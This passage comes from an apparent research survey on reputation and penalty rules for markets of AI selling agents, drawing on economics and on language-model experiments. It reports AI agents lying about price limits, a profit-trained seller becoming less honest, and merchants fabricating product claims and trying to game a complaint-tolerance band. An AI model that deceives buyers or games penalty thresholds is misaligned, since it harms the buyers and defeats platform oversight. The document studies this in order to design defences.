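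A longer version of the paper, Tergiman and Villeval (2019), gives some evidence of this. Among managers who lied at least once, 8.6% of those who met a new investor each round never told a detectable lie and always reported three stars truthfully, compared with 47.4% of those who stayed with the same investor. Managers with a regular investor had reason to be careful, because investors who had just caught their manager lying invested in only 16% of the following rounds, compared with 58.4% when they had caught no lie.

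Yet investors earned no more with a regular manager than with a new one each round, averaging 154.9 and 154.7 tokens respectively. Refusing to invest punishes the manager, but in this game it also costs the investor money on average. Investors' earnings rose to 180.1 tokens when each had two regular managers competing for their money. After catching one in a lie, they could move to the other, and 53% did. They would have earned about 201 tokens if they had known the truth, and they earned only 151 when the two managers changed every round. These results are encouraging for registries, which work by sending buyers to other sellers, although the competing managers still told deniable lies about half the time they had the chance.

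There are two reasons not to apply these figures directly to a registry. First, the experiment made investment profitable on average even if the investor ignored the announcement, so lies did less harm than they might elsewhere. Second, reputation in the experiment meant one investor's memory of one manager, while a registry can combine reports from many buyers, which makes a lie much harder to deny.

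If managers announced two stars only when they had two, a star would follow two thirds of those announcements. Given the frequencies in the table, a star would follow only about 51% of the two-star announcements made by managers with a regular investor. Each investor heard about 14 such announcements, too few to tell 51% from 67% with any confidence. After about 40, the gap would be roughly twice the usual random error. A busy AI seller might make 40 sales in an hour. A registry could therefore detect a habit of lying without being able to prove any single lie, as long as it recorded the outcome of every sale, including those that led to no complaint.

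### How language models bargain

The managers in Lyon had to announce something, so they couldn't hide a bad portfolio by keeping quiet. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) gave language models more choice. Their agents haggled over groceries such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. The seller had a minimum price, the buyer had a maximum, and a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time.

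The experiment varied who knew the other side's limit. Five models each played 320 games against copies of themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was given both limits, then read each conversation and rated honesty from 0 to 4 in every game where at least one side didn't know the other's limit. A score of 0 is an outright lie, 1 is a misleading claim that is technically true, 2 is withholding information without misleading, and 4 is being helpful even against one's own interest.

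When only one side knew the other's limit, the informed agent's average honesty was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model. In one game where neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus 4.7 told a buyer that it couldn't sell a loaf of bread for less than $2.30, when its true limit was $1.32. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that outright lies like this were rare and that agents mostly misled or withheld information. The averages alone can't confirm this, because an agent that lied in 45% of games and withheld information in the rest would also average 1.1.

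The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting. On a similar scale for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to accept them, they averaged between 2.25 and 2.69. Even so, an informed seller got only 28% to 42% of the gains from trade, because it tended to give way to the buyer's low opening offers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that dishonesty didn't benefit the informed agents. That may be right, but they didn't compare these agents with honest ones in the same position, which might have done even worse.

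The results were different when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as a seller with its own profit as the only goal. They used two training methods. The first raised prices by 35% of the gains from trade and lowered honesty ratings by 0.44 points, while the second raised prices by 47% of the gains and lowered ratings by 0.72 points. With the second method, the average buyer paid slightly more than its own limit, so it would have been better off not trading. The sellers also lost 13% and 28% of all possible deals, respectively, by asking too much.

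Some of the fall in honesty may reflect aggressive pricing more than false statements. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B to play both buyer and seller, and compared it with the untrained model in a sale of a bag of salt. As sellers, both models opened with a bland sentence about finding a fair price, but the trained model asked for $7.00 and the untrained one asked for $5.50. The trained model scored 0 for honesty as a seller, while the untrained one scored 2. The trained model may have told a plainer lie in the second round, when the deal closed. Still, a registry that used a language model as a judge would need to check that the judge was rating statements and not prices.

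These results are also a weak guide to how agents would describe a used car. A seller that exaggerates its lowest price is bluffing about itself, which many buyers expect, and the buyer gets the same rice either way. The games were also one-shot, so the agents had no reputation to lose. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that a routine language-model judge can detect this deception, but their judge knew the true limits. A registry usually won't have equivalent information, such as the mechanic's report on the car.

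### Rules that could penalise omission

A platform could require every seller to fill in certain fields, such as whether the car has been in an accident and whether the seller has an inspection report. This turns some omissions into lies. A seller with the March report must either disclose it or make a false statement that the platform can save. The required fields also help honest sellers without evidence, because buyers can distinguish them from sellers who are hiding something.

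But this only works if sellers answer truthfully, and the field increases the reward for a false answer. In the car example, if buyers believe a seller that says it has no report, they will pay it 50. A seller with a car worth 20 can then gain 30 by lying, whereas without the field it could gain 23.3 by staying silent. Fields also cover only the faults that someone thought to ask about. A seller can bury a bad answer under hundreds of pages of attachments, although this will hinder a buyer's agent that reads quickly less than it would a person.

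Requiring more information doesn't always help. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) varied what language-model agents could see in controlled games and found that too little information can block beneficial trades, but extra detail can intensify competition over the gains. It seems sensible to require sellers to disclose facts about the goods but not private matters such as their lowest price.

Random audits could discourage false answers in the fields. An auditor would pick some of the sellers that claim to have no report and ask local workshops, insurers and previous owners whether one exists. Under the deterrence condition, if a seller would lose future trade worth 300 by getting caught, and a false answer earns it 30, the auditor has to expose at least 10% of false answers. If an audit finds a hidden report only half the time, the auditor has to check one in five of the sellers that claim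 to have none. Unlike complaints, audits don't depend on a buyer noticing anything, so they could also work for credence goods. The ERC-8004 draft would not allow them, because only an agent's owner or operator can request a check.

Finally, a platform could require a log of every document the selling agent opened before the sale, as evidence of what it knew. Such evidence is hard to get for a human dealer. To stop the seller from editing the log later, the platform could store it or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it at the time of sale. The log would probably contain the principal's trade secrets, so the platform could let only an independent auditor open it, and only after a dispute.

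A log can show that the report was in the agent's files, but not that the agent noticed it among a thousand other pages. An auditor could test this by replaying the sale with a copy of the agent, using the real report in half of the replays and a report of a healthy gearbox in the other half. If the agent regularly praises the gearbox when the report is good and never mentions it when the report is bad, the omission is unlikely to be an accident. The auditor could also test whether the missing fact mattered by giving it to the buyer's agent and seeing whether the agent still buys. Nobody can replay a sale this way with human traders. The tests require the same version of the model and enough replays to average out its random variation.

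If the log includes the agent's private reasoning, that reasoning might reveal intent directly, as it did with the insider tip. A registry shouldn't rely on this, because an operator that expects penalties can use a model that doesn't write out its reasoning. Logs also can't reveal what the principal kept from the agent, so an auditor still has to ask someone else who knows, such as the mechanic.

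No published experiment seems to have penalised AI agents for omission and measured whether they then disclosed more. One study of complaint-based penalties counts attributes that sellers invent but not those they withhold, and a simulated market compares only advertised quality with true quality. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) makes language-model experts liable for inadequate treatment, which eliminates such treatment, but the liability does not cover withholding information. Researchers could test omission fairly simply by giving selling agents files that record a known defect, then penalising only false claims in one market and both false claims and omissions in another. The comparison would show whether a penalty for false claims leads sellers to disclose the defect or only to stop mentioning it.

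## Setting a penalty from unreliable complaints

A rule that penalizes only false claims still needs a way to find them. A platform that lists a million jackets can't test whether each one is waterproof. It can see who complains, but many buyers of a leaking jacket never do, and some buyers complain about a good one because it arrived late. A complaint against an honest seller is a false complaint. If the platform acts on every complaint, it will punish honest sellers, but lying will become profitable if it ignores too many.

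### Why honest sellers sometimes pay for bad luck

Economists call this problem imperfect monitoring. Whoever enforces the rule sees only a signal, and bad luck can produce the same signal as cheating. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied it in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less so that the price stays high. Each firm would gain by quietly producing more than its share. The others see only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree that whenever the market price drops below a trigger price, they will all compete normally for a fixed time before restricting output again.

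In equilibrium no firm cheats, but low demand still sets off price wars from time to time. The firms fight these price wars even though they know nobody cheated, because a firm that expected no punishment would overproduce.

A platform has one advantage over a cartel, which is that it can punish one seller and leave the rest alone. But if it promised never to punish a seller who might only have been unlucky, it would hardly ever punish anyone.

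Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, calculated how much a seller loses to unreliable complaints in a market like eBay's. The seller makes one sale per round and can do careful work at an extra cost e. Careful work disappoints the buyer with probability α, and careless work with a higher probability β. Buyers bid less for a seller with recent negative ratings. If buyers value good work highly enough relative to its cost, the seller is careful most of the time. But even in the best equilibrium, it earns an average of αe/(β−α) less per round than it would if it could commit to careful work.

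The seller of address lists pays $2 to check a list. Suppose 5% of checked lists and 60% of unchecked ones disappoint the buyer. The shortfall is then 0.05 × $2/0.55, or about $0.18 per sale. Now suppose 5% of buyers leave the opposite of the rating they meant. The chance of a negative rating rises to 9.5% for a checked list and falls to 59% for an unchecked one, so the shortfall roughly doubles to $0.38. Publishing more of the seller's history doesn't reduce the shortfall.

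Dellarocas also found that the most efficient policy is to count a missing rating as positive, which a platform that looks only at complaints does automatically. But if only half of disappointed buyers report, buyers have to value good work twice as highly, relative to the seller's cost, for the best equilibrium to be possible than if all of them reported.

### What a proportional penalty does to an honest seller

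CARP, a penalty rule that researchers published in July 2026, is meant to deter lying without harming honest sellers. The researchers designed it for AI sellers that write their own product listings and invent features to keep up with rivals. It bases penalties on complaints and never checks a claim against the product.

The underlying model has two equations, one for complaints and one for reputation. Let f be the seller's fabrication rate, the share of the claims it adds to a listing that are untrue. Let r be its reputation, between 0 and 1, and let b(r) be its exposure, which rises with reputation because buyers prefer trusted sellers. The harm it does in a round is H = b(r)·f. A misled buyer complains with probability p_det and a satisfied one with probability p_false, so the complaint rate is

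D = p_det·H + p_false·(1−H) + ε,

where ε is random variation. The platform sees D and none of the things on the right-hand side.

Reputation recovers by a fraction ρ of its distance from 1 each round, and then loses the penalty P:

new r = r + ρ(1−r) − P.

The simplest penalty is proportional to complaints, P = cD, where c sets its strength. An honest seller misleads nobody, so H is 0 and D is p_false on average. Its reputation stops falling when the recovery equals the penalty, which means ρ(1−r) = c·p_false, or

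r = 1 − c·p_false/ρ.

Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain and reputation recovers a fifth of its lost value each round. An honest seller's reputation then ends up near 0.75 when c is 1 and near 0.25 when c is 3. The platform could spare honest sellers by lowering c, but that would also reduce the penalty for lying. Since c scales the penalties from true and false complaints alike, no value of c both protects honest sellers and deters lies.

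### The forgiven band and the slope

CARP changes the penalty in two ways:

P = c(1+λr)·max(0, D−τ).

The platform forgives complaints up to a rate τ and penalises only the excess. It sets τ slightly above the false complaint rate, at p_false·(1+margin). With 5% false complaints and a margin of 25%, τ is 6.25%. An honest seller with a complaint rate of 5% receives no penalty, and its reputation climbs back to 1.

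The slope λ increases the penalty for sellers with better reputations. In CARP's model, buyers are less likely to catch a lie from a seller with a good reputation, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. A flat penalty would therefore be weakest against the sellers that reach the most buyers. The designers derive a λ of about 3.6, which makes the penalty for each excess complaint 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with no reputation. Under the beta rule, by contrast, a long good record reduces the effect of each new complaint.

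Without the band, the slope would do harm, because it multiplies the penalty for false complaints as well as true ones, and honest sellers are the ones with high reputations. In the example with c at 1, adding a λ of 3.6 to the proportional penalty would lower an honest seller's resting point from 0.75 to 0.39.

A band also works less well for small sellers, because their complaint rates vary more. With the 6.25% band, an honest seller that makes 100 sales in a round is penalized if it gets seven or more complaints, which happens by chance in about 23% of rounds. An honest seller with 1,000 sales exceeds the band in only about 4% of rounds. To bring the smaller seller's risk below 1%, the platform would have to forgive up to 11 complaints per 100 sales, which would leave much more room for lies.

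### How much a careful liar can hide

Suppose a seller knows the rule and tells just enough lies to keep its complaint rate at τ. Assume that its listings reach the full audience, so that b(r) is 1 and H equals f, and ignore random variation. Its complaint rate is p_false + (p_det − p_false)·f. Setting this equal to p_false·(1+margin) gives the largest fabrication rate that carries no penalty:

f* = margin·p_false/(p_det − p_false).

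If misled buyers complain 60% of the time, the band in the example allows f* = 0.25 × 0.05/0.55, or about 2.3%. The wider band that protects small sellers allows almost 11%.

CARP reports a harm of 0.023 for its base case, and the formula gives the same value with these inputs. Harm equals f* here because CARP also assumes full exposure. The formula also matches CARP's figure of 0.125 when the false complaint rate quadruples to 20%. But when p_det drops to 0.3, CARP reports 0.088, while the formula gives 0.05. No single margin and base detection rate fits all three figures, so some other input must differ in that case. It may be the margin, since CARP recomputes the rule for each case and a margin of 0.44 would produce 0.088. The formula is safer to rely on than the claim that harm rises gently as complaints get less informative.

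The rule stops working when p_det falls to p_false·(1+margin), because f* then reaches 1 and a seller can invent everything it adds without penalty. In the example, this happens when only 6.25% of misled buyers complain. The rate could easily be lower for credence goods, since a buyer who can't tell a thorough security audit from a worthless one has no more reason to complain about the worthless one.

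The slope can't penalize lies inside the band, because it multiplies an excess of zero. This matters for the trusted sellers the slope was meant to restrain. If 60% of a new seller's misled buyers complain, and a lie by the most trusted seller is 4.6 times less likely to draw a complaint, only 13% of the most trusted seller's misled buyers complain. That seller can then fabricate about 16% of its added claims without penalty.

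Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, had already found both faults of a forgiven band in a model of people who break a rule either deliberately or by accident. One example is a taxpayer who leaves out income and says he forgot it. If the authorities punish anyone whose offences exceed the accident rate by any amount, they will punish innocent people again and again, however long the record gets. If they allow a fixed margin above the accident rate, people can offend deliberately within it and escape almost all punishment.

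His solution is a margin that shrinks as the record gets longer. With an accident rate of 5%, the margin could be about 4 percentage points after 100 occasions, 1.4 after 1,000 and 0.5 after 10,000. It must shrink slowly enough that chance variation stays within it. An innocent person then faces only a finite number of punishments, and someone who keeps offending deliberately gains nothing in the long run.

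This idea suits a busy AI seller better than it suits taxpayers, because the seller could quickly build a record of 10,000 sales. But Rubinstein's offender cares only about average payoffs over an endless future, and a less patient seller could exploit a long record. If lying raises its complaint rate to 60%, a seller with 10,000 clean sales could lie in roughly 90 more before its overall rate passed the limit. A platform might therefore want to check recent complaints separately and allow a wider band for them.

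### The numbers a platform has to assume

CARP needs facts about buyers in general, but not about individual products. To set τ, the platform has to know how often satisfied buyers complain. To set λ, it has to know how much less often buyers report lies by trusted sellers. Someone also has to choose the margin, the penalty strength c and the recovery rate ρ.

Errors in these inputs can undo the benefits of the band. Suppose the platform assumes 5% false complaints, but buyers of one kind of shoe complain 8% of the time because sizes vary. Honest sellers of that shoe exceed the band every round, and with c at 1, λ at 3.6 and ρ at 0.2, their reputations settle near 0.69. If the true rate in another category is 2%, a liar in that category can fabricate about 7% of its added claims without a penalty, three times as much as intended.

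Dellarocas, in *Analyzing the economic efficiency of eBay-like online reputation reporting mechanisms*, considered sellers who choose how good to say their products are, and buyers who forgive small disappointments. Sellers can permanently overstate their quality if buyers tolerate too many negative ratings, but honest sellers have to understate theirs to avoid disappointing anyone if buyers tolerate too few. The right threshold for negative ratings depends on how forgiving buyers are and how much their experiences vary.

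Dellarocas found that buyers in a simple market could estimate this threshold if they knew how many sales had received no rating. eBay didn't publish that number at the time, but a platform that runs its own registry has it. The estimate becomes harder when buyers differ in how forgiving they are, as they surely do. The shoe example shows why one threshold for a whole marketplace could be unfair.

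The platform could measure p_false and p_det by buying some products, inspecting them and comparing the results with the complaints. Checking a sample would cost much less than checking every listing. CARP's designers leave the continuous adjustment of the band to future work.

### How AI sellers behaved in simulated markets

The experimenters built their markets from real catalogues covering 3,350 brands and 793,678 products. A language model acted as the merchant for each brand. Each merchant started with a listing that left out some of the product's recorded attributes and could add claims to it. After each round, the experimenters compared the listing with the full record and counted unsupported additions as fabrications. They used this comparison to simulate complaints, but did not use it directly to set the merchant's reputation or the penalty.

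They tested the open-weight models Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B and the closed models GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Both experiments used 30 competing merchants. The comparison of penalty rules ran for five rounds, and the test of what makes merchants honest ran for six. They repeated both experiments with 30 different draws of the market.

Competition sharply increased fabrication. Merchants with distinctive products invented almost nothing, but when many merchants sold similar goods, they fabricated 63–80% of the claims they added, even though they were instructed to list only attributes their product had. These percentages exclude the rest of each listing, so a listing could still be mostly true.

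The experimenters also tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, including a polite request, a strict prohibition and an appeal to ethics. Depending on the model and wording, fabrication ranged from 43% to 93% when the merchant also had orders to beat its competitors, and from 52% to 83% when it had orders to match them. The only wording that helped much was a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a lower reputation. Under orders to beat competitors, this warning reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but Gemma and Llama stayed at 81% and 72%.

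These figures partly reflect contradictory orders. One prompt told merchants that winning was their only objective, and the other told them to ignore generic disclaimers. A model could easily take the honesty instruction for one of these disclaimers. The figures are still relevant to a real market, because a principal who wants sales could write such a prompt. But they are weak evidence of how often the same models would lie for a principal who simply asked them to sell a jacket.

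In a separate test, language-model buyers preferred a listing with invented features to an honest listing for the same product. Llama chose the dishonest listing almost every time. Gemma chose it least often, but still did so 80% of the time when it contained one invented feature. The buyers had instructions to pick the best value from the listed attributes and price, and they could not check either listing, so their preference for the longer list is unsurprising.

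The comparison of penalty rules is more informative. It included the beta rule and two statistical methods that look for a change in a stream of data. The table shows how much of its normal sales volume an honest seller kept under each rule.

| Rule | Honest seller's sales retained |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Flat penalty, with c at 3 | 91% |
| CARP without the forgiven band | 89% |
| EWMA: an average that gives recent complaints more weight | 96% |
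| Beta rule | 96% |
| CUSUM: a penalty once excess complaints add up to a set total | 96% |
| CARP | 100% |

CARP also had the lowest combined cost to buyers and honest sellers for all four models. Its advantage for honest sellers comes from the band, since the figure was 89% without it.

The experiment may not show the true size of that advantage. The experimenters generated the complaints from their own model, so they could place the band just above a noise level they had chosen, whereas an actual platform would have to estimate the noise level. Five rounds may also be too few to show the full damage from the other rules. In the earlier example, a flat penalty with c at 1 lowers an honest seller's reputation from 1 to 0.83 in five rounds, but eventually to 0.75. Every merchant in the comparison also had an extra component, described below, that prompted it to reconsider its listing when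 its score fell, so the results don't show how well CARP would work among merchants without it.

The experimenters then tried to get merchants to exploit the band. They told the language model playing the merchants that the platform forgave a small rate of complaints and that it should stay just under the limit, but they didn't reveal the limit. The merchants fabricated between 47% and 77% of their added claims, far more than the band would forgive, and lost reputation as a result. Harm to buyers under CARP was between 0.24 and 0.35, roughly 10 to 15 times the 0.023 that a perfectly calculating liar would have caused.

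CARP, EWMA and the beta rule all contained the harm to about the same extent here. CUSUM allowed between 0.52 and 0.71, because a merchant could make sales between penalties. These merchants failed to find the limit, but that is weak evidence that other sellers would fail. A principal with many listings could gradually raise the number of false claims on each and note when its reputation started to fall. The estimate of f* is a better basis for planning because it already assumes that the liar will succeed.

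### Whether the penalty makes the seller honest

A reputation penalty can protect buyers without changing what a seller writes. Since harm is exposure times fabrication, a liar that loses half its audience does half as much harm even if it keeps lying. In the gaming test, merchants fabricated about half or more of their added claims, but the harm was much lower because fewer buyers saw them. This protection depends on where the buyers go instead, because if every competitor is padding its listings too, a buyer who avoids one liar may buy from another.

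CARP's designers added a short reflection note, called SPARC, to find out whether the penalty also changed the merchants' behaviour. After a round in which a merchant's reputation falls, ordinary program code outside the language model inserts the note into the merchant's instructions. The note tells the merchant that its score and sales fell because of its latest change to the listing, and that it should reverse that change. It doesn't mention honesty or identify the false claim. A version with memory keeps the lesson for the rest of the run and tells the merchant not to bring the change back.

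The experiment compared four groups, or arms. In two of them, merchants received a neutral note, similar in length to the SPARC note, that asked them to think about their working method. The code inserted the neutral note in the same rounds that the corresponding merchant in arm D received the SPARC note, so that timing couldn't explain a difference.

| Arm | Reputation penalty | Note | Effect on fabrication |
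|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | Baseline |
| B | None | Neutral | Almost the same as A, within 4 percentage points |
| C | CARP | Neutral | About the same as B |
| D | CARP | SPARC with memory | 17 to 62 points lower than B, depending on the model |

The important comparison for a platform is between arms B and C. Merchants in arm C could see their reputation and sales each round, and were told that sales depended on reputation. They lost customers when they lied, but this penalty by itself barely made them more honest. They wrote nearly the same listings as merchants that faced no penalty for lying.

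With the SPARC note, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the closed ones, which fabricated less to begin with. Merchants without memory went back to inventing attributes as soon as their reputations recovered, then corrected themselves after being penalised again. With memory, fabrication stayed at about 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma.

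CARP's designers conclude that merchants became honest out of self-interest, in response to a "felt" penalty, meaning that the merchant's own score and sales had fallen. But the experiment can't separate a response to that loss from obedience to the note, because SPARC includes an order to reverse the merchant's last change and the neutral note doesn't. When the designers tried a version of the note that appeared every round, whether or not the score had fallen, merchants became honest even where lying carried no penalty, a result the designers attribute to compliance. A note can therefore change what merchants write without any loss of sales, and in arm D the penalty may have mainly determined when the order arrived.

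The designers also classified the reasons that merchants gave for changing their listings. Under the penalty with SPARC, merchants blamed a fall in score or sales on a claim they had added in 62–80% of these explanations, but they almost never did so when lying carried no penalty. This doesn't settle the matter either, since the merchants had just read in the note that their own change was to blame. A more useful comparison is with merchants whose prompt explained in every round how false claims lead to complaints and lost sales. They often gave the same kind of explanation, but their fabrication rate stayed near 50%, compared with 6–31% under SPARC, so knowing about the penalty was not enough to make them act on it.

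SPARC also does not identify which of a merchant's claims are true. Suppose an honest merchant correctly adds that its jacket is waterproof, and in the same round an unlucky run of false complaints pushes it outside the forgiven band. The merchant will get a note instructing it to remove the statement and, in the version with memory, never to restore it. Buyers would lose accurate information. A wider band makes such mistakes rarer, but it also lets merchants lie more without penalty.

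All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and the size of the effect varied widely among them. A more capable model might work out the link between its claims and its sales without a note, or find the edge of the forgiven band. The experiment supports neither prediction. It also leaves out merchants that collude, buyers that learn from experience and sellers with reputations on several platforms.

A platform would also find SPARC hard to use because it would not control the sellers' agents. The experimenters could insert whatever they liked into the merchants' instructions, but on an open market, each seller decides what its agent reads. The platform could send the same words as an ordinary notification, but the seller's software might filter it out, and a cautious agent might refuse to follow instructions in an outside message.

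The principal might install something like SPARC voluntarily. If false claims cost the principal more in future sales than they bring in now, an agent that ignores its falling score is losing the principal money, which is a reason to fix the agent. The principal has no such reason if the lies stay inside the band, or if it plans to leave the market before the complaints arrive. If a principal refuses, the platform can still reduce its sales, as long as the complaints the platform receives are from real customers.

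## False ratings and collusion among raters

The customers in the previous section could be mistaken, but they had nothing to gain from a false report. In an actual market, sellers gain from false praise of themselves and false complaints about their rivals. Customers can also gain more by threatening a seller with a bad review than by posting one to warn strangers.

### How dishonest raters weaken the penalty

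Suppose the seller of address lists has 18 good reports and 2 bad ones, and gets a third bad one for selling an unchecked list. Its score under the beta rule falls from 0.86 to 0.83. Seven fake good reports would restore it, and the seller could buy them or exchange praise with another seller. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* covers this under an older name, ballot stuffing. Xiong and colleagues found that leaving an ERC-8004 report on Base costs a median of $0.0027, so seven would cost about two cents. False praise reduces v, the profit lost with a bad record, because the seller can repair the record instead of losing business. If the repair costs two cents, a lie that earns $2 is always profitable.

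False attacks on rivals, or bad-mouthing, give sellers less reason to protect their records by lowering the effective δ. Suppose that in each round there is a probability q that an attack ruins an honest seller's record. The seller then keeps its future trade only with probability 1−q, however well it behaves, so δ shrinks to δ(1−q). With 30% of lies recorded, the threshold for δ rises from 0.625 to 0.69 if q is 10% and to 0.78 if q is 20%.

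Such attacks can take very little effort. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found on ERC-8004 had 1,552 reports averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000, which the contract would accept, would bring that average to zero. This would fool only buyers who include the attacker among the reviewers whose ratings they average. Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median, which an attacker can control only by supplying about half of the reports.

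Retaliation and silence both reduce p. If fear of a bad rating in return stops half of the buyers who would have reported an unchecked list, p falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and the threshold for δ rises to 0.77. Buyers who don't bother to report also lower p.

Threats can lower either v or p. If 10% of buyers threaten an honest seller with a bad review and get their $10 back, its average profit falls from $4 to $3 per sale, and so does v. A buyer who was cheated can offer the seller silence in return for a refund, which lowers p.

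### Retaliation and silence on eBay

*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) studied about 700,000 eBay sales from 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers could rate each other at the time, and each rating appeared immediately. About 70% of traders on each side left a rating. Both sides left one in 64% of sales, compared with the 49% expected if they had decided independently. Sellers rated 87% of the buyers who had already rated them, compared with 51% of those who hadn't.

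In the roughly 460,000 sales where both sides left a rating, only 1.8% of buyers left a problematic one, meaning negative, neutral or later withdrawn. Bolton and colleagues' counts imply that buyers who left a problematic rating first got one back at least four times in five. Sellers who gave a negative rating did so a median of 0.77 days after a negative rating from the buyer, compared with 2.98 days after a positive one. Some of these buyers may have deserved the ratings they got. But most buyers who gave a problematic rating and received a positive one had waited for the seller to rate first, which suggests they knew the risk of retaliation.

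A seller could also retaliate to gain leverage, answering a bad rating with another and then offering to cancel both. Apart from a court ruling or a buyer's failure to pay, a rating could be removed only if both sides agreed to withdraw. Bolton, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets*, found in a laboratory experiment that letting traders withdraw ratings unilaterally reduces the incentive for this kind of gaming.

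The 1.8% figure therefore probably understates how many buyers were unhappy, though the ratings alone can't show by how much. Dellarocas explains eBay's low share of negative ratings differently. In his model, the feedback system keeps most sellers cooperative, so buyers have little to complain about. Both explanations could be partly right.

Dissatisfied buyers may also stay silent even when they don't fear retaliation. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) cites work by Nosko and Tadelis showing that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. Suppose two sellers each make 1,000 sales, and the first disappoints 5% of its buyers while the second disappoints 30%. If 70% of satisfied buyers leave a rating but only 10% of disappointed ones do, disappointed buyers will account for about 0.7% of the first seller's ratings and 5.8%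 of the second's.

| | First seller | Second seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who were satisfied | 95% | 70% |
| Good ratings as a share of all ratings | 99.3% | 94.2% |
| Score if a missing rating counts as good | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Good ratings as a share of all sales | 66.5% | 49.0% |

A gap of 25 percentage points shrinks to 5 in the usual score. It shrinks further if the platform counts missing ratings as good, the policy that Dellarocas found most efficient in his model. Dividing by all sales preserves most of the gap but would be unfair to sellers whose customers rarely leave ratings, so a platform should compare sellers only with others in a similar trade.

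eBay considered two remedies for retaliation. One was to hide each rating until it could no longer influence the other side's. The other, which eBay introduced in spring 2007, let buyers add separate ratings of the seller that the seller couldn't answer. Bolton and colleagues didn't want to remove reciprocity completely, because it also prompts satisfied traders to report, and without it the record might overstate the number of bad sales. Their laboratory tests supported changing how feedback flows, with gains in accuracy, trust and efficient trade.

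AI buyers may have less reason than eBay's customers did to fear retaliatory ratings, because on ERC-8004 a seller can rate only registered agents, and most reviewers are ordinary wallets. Getting buyers to report should also be easier, because software can file a report after every purchase at almost no cost.

### Requiring a purchase

When eBay introduced feedback in 1996, any member could rate any other, as anyone can on ERC-8004 now. eBay ended this in 1999 and 2000 by allowing only ratings that concerned a transaction. Xiong and colleagues recommend a similar rule for ERC-8004, requiring each report to point to a payment or a confirmed task. This would be a drastic change, since only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there normally use, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the reports.

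This defence depends on fake purchases being expensive. A rival has to pay $10 for each bad report on the address lists, but a seller who buys from an accomplice gets the money back and loses only the platform's fee. With a 5% fee, seven fake purchases cost $3.50. That would deter a lie worth $2 if the registry recorded every lie. If it records only 30%, the expected cost of repair is $1.05, so the lie is profitable. Without a fee, the requirement adds hardly any cost to false praise.

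### Weighting raters by their own standing

A registry could also give less weight to raters whom others distrust. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed a well-known method, EigenTrust, in 2003 for file-sharing networks. Each agent divides one unit of trust among the others according to how well they have served it. An agent's overall standing is the sum of the trust it receives, weighted by the givers' standings. Because each standing depends on others, a computer can start with equal standings and recalculate them until they barely change.

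Suppose agents A and B each give 90% of their trust to the other and 10% to C, whose work is poor, while C divides its trust equally between A and B. Each starts with a standing of 1/3. After one round, C has a standing of 0.067 (0.1 × 1/3 from each of A and B), while A and B have 0.467 each. The standings settle at 5/11 for A, 5/11 for B and 1/11 for C. If C then files a false complaint against another seller, the complaint carries about 9% of the total weight instead of 33%.

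Now suppose B keeps serving A well but agrees with C that they will give all their trust to each other. Nobody gives A any trust, so its standing drops to zero after one round, and the colluders have all the influence. EigenTrust counters this by choosing some agents as trustworthy in advance and returning a fixed share of the total to them each round. If A is the chosen agent and gets 20%, it keeps a standing of 0.20, while B has 0.44 and C has 0.36. The colluders still dominate because A trusted B. In a larger market, more honest agents would trust each other and less of the total would go to the pair. But EigenTrust uses one number for both the quality of an agent's service and the honesty of its ratings, and B can serve A well while rating others dishonestly.

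Other designs rate providers separately for each buyer. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives a provider's rating from chains of payments that link it to businesses the buyer already trusts. The paper's data cover 66 million agent transactions worth $6.1 million, or about nine cents each. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending. This made manipulation about 23 times harder than with collaborative filtering, a common method that relies on similarities between customers.

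Such methods can resist collusion because honest agents control the links into a group of colluders. In *AgentValve* (2026), agents limit how much they will entrust to each other. Colluders can freely raise the limits among themselves, but that doesn't raise the amount honest agents will risk on them. A single market-wide score sets no such limit, so a buyer's agent that pays any seller scoring above 90 could lose any amount.

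### Paying raters for the truth

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed paying raters according to how well their reports predict other raters' reports, so the platform never needs to learn the truth about the product.

Suppose half of all sellers are careful and half are careless. A buyer finds a careful seller's list good 90% of the time and a careless seller's list good 30% of the time. A good list is therefore evidence that the seller is careful. By Bayes' rule, a buyer who got one should think there is a 75% chance that another buyer got a good list from the same seller. After a bad list, the chance is 37.5%.

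The platform treats a rater's report as one of these predictions and compares it with a second rater's report. It pays the first rater $1 minus the square of the prediction error. For example, a rater who reports "good" has in effect predicted a 75% chance that the second rater will report "good". If the second rater does, the error is 0.25 and the payment is about $0.94.

| First rater's report | Paid if the second rater reports "good" | Paid if the second rater reports "bad" |
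|---|---|---|
| Good | $0.94 | $0.44 |
| Bad | $0.61 | $0.86 |

Suppose the second rater is truthful. A first rater who got a good list expects $0.81 for saying so and $0.67 for lying. One who got a bad list expects $0.77 for saying so and $0.63 for lying. Honesty earns an extra 14 cents in either case, so each rater does best by telling the truth if everyone else does.

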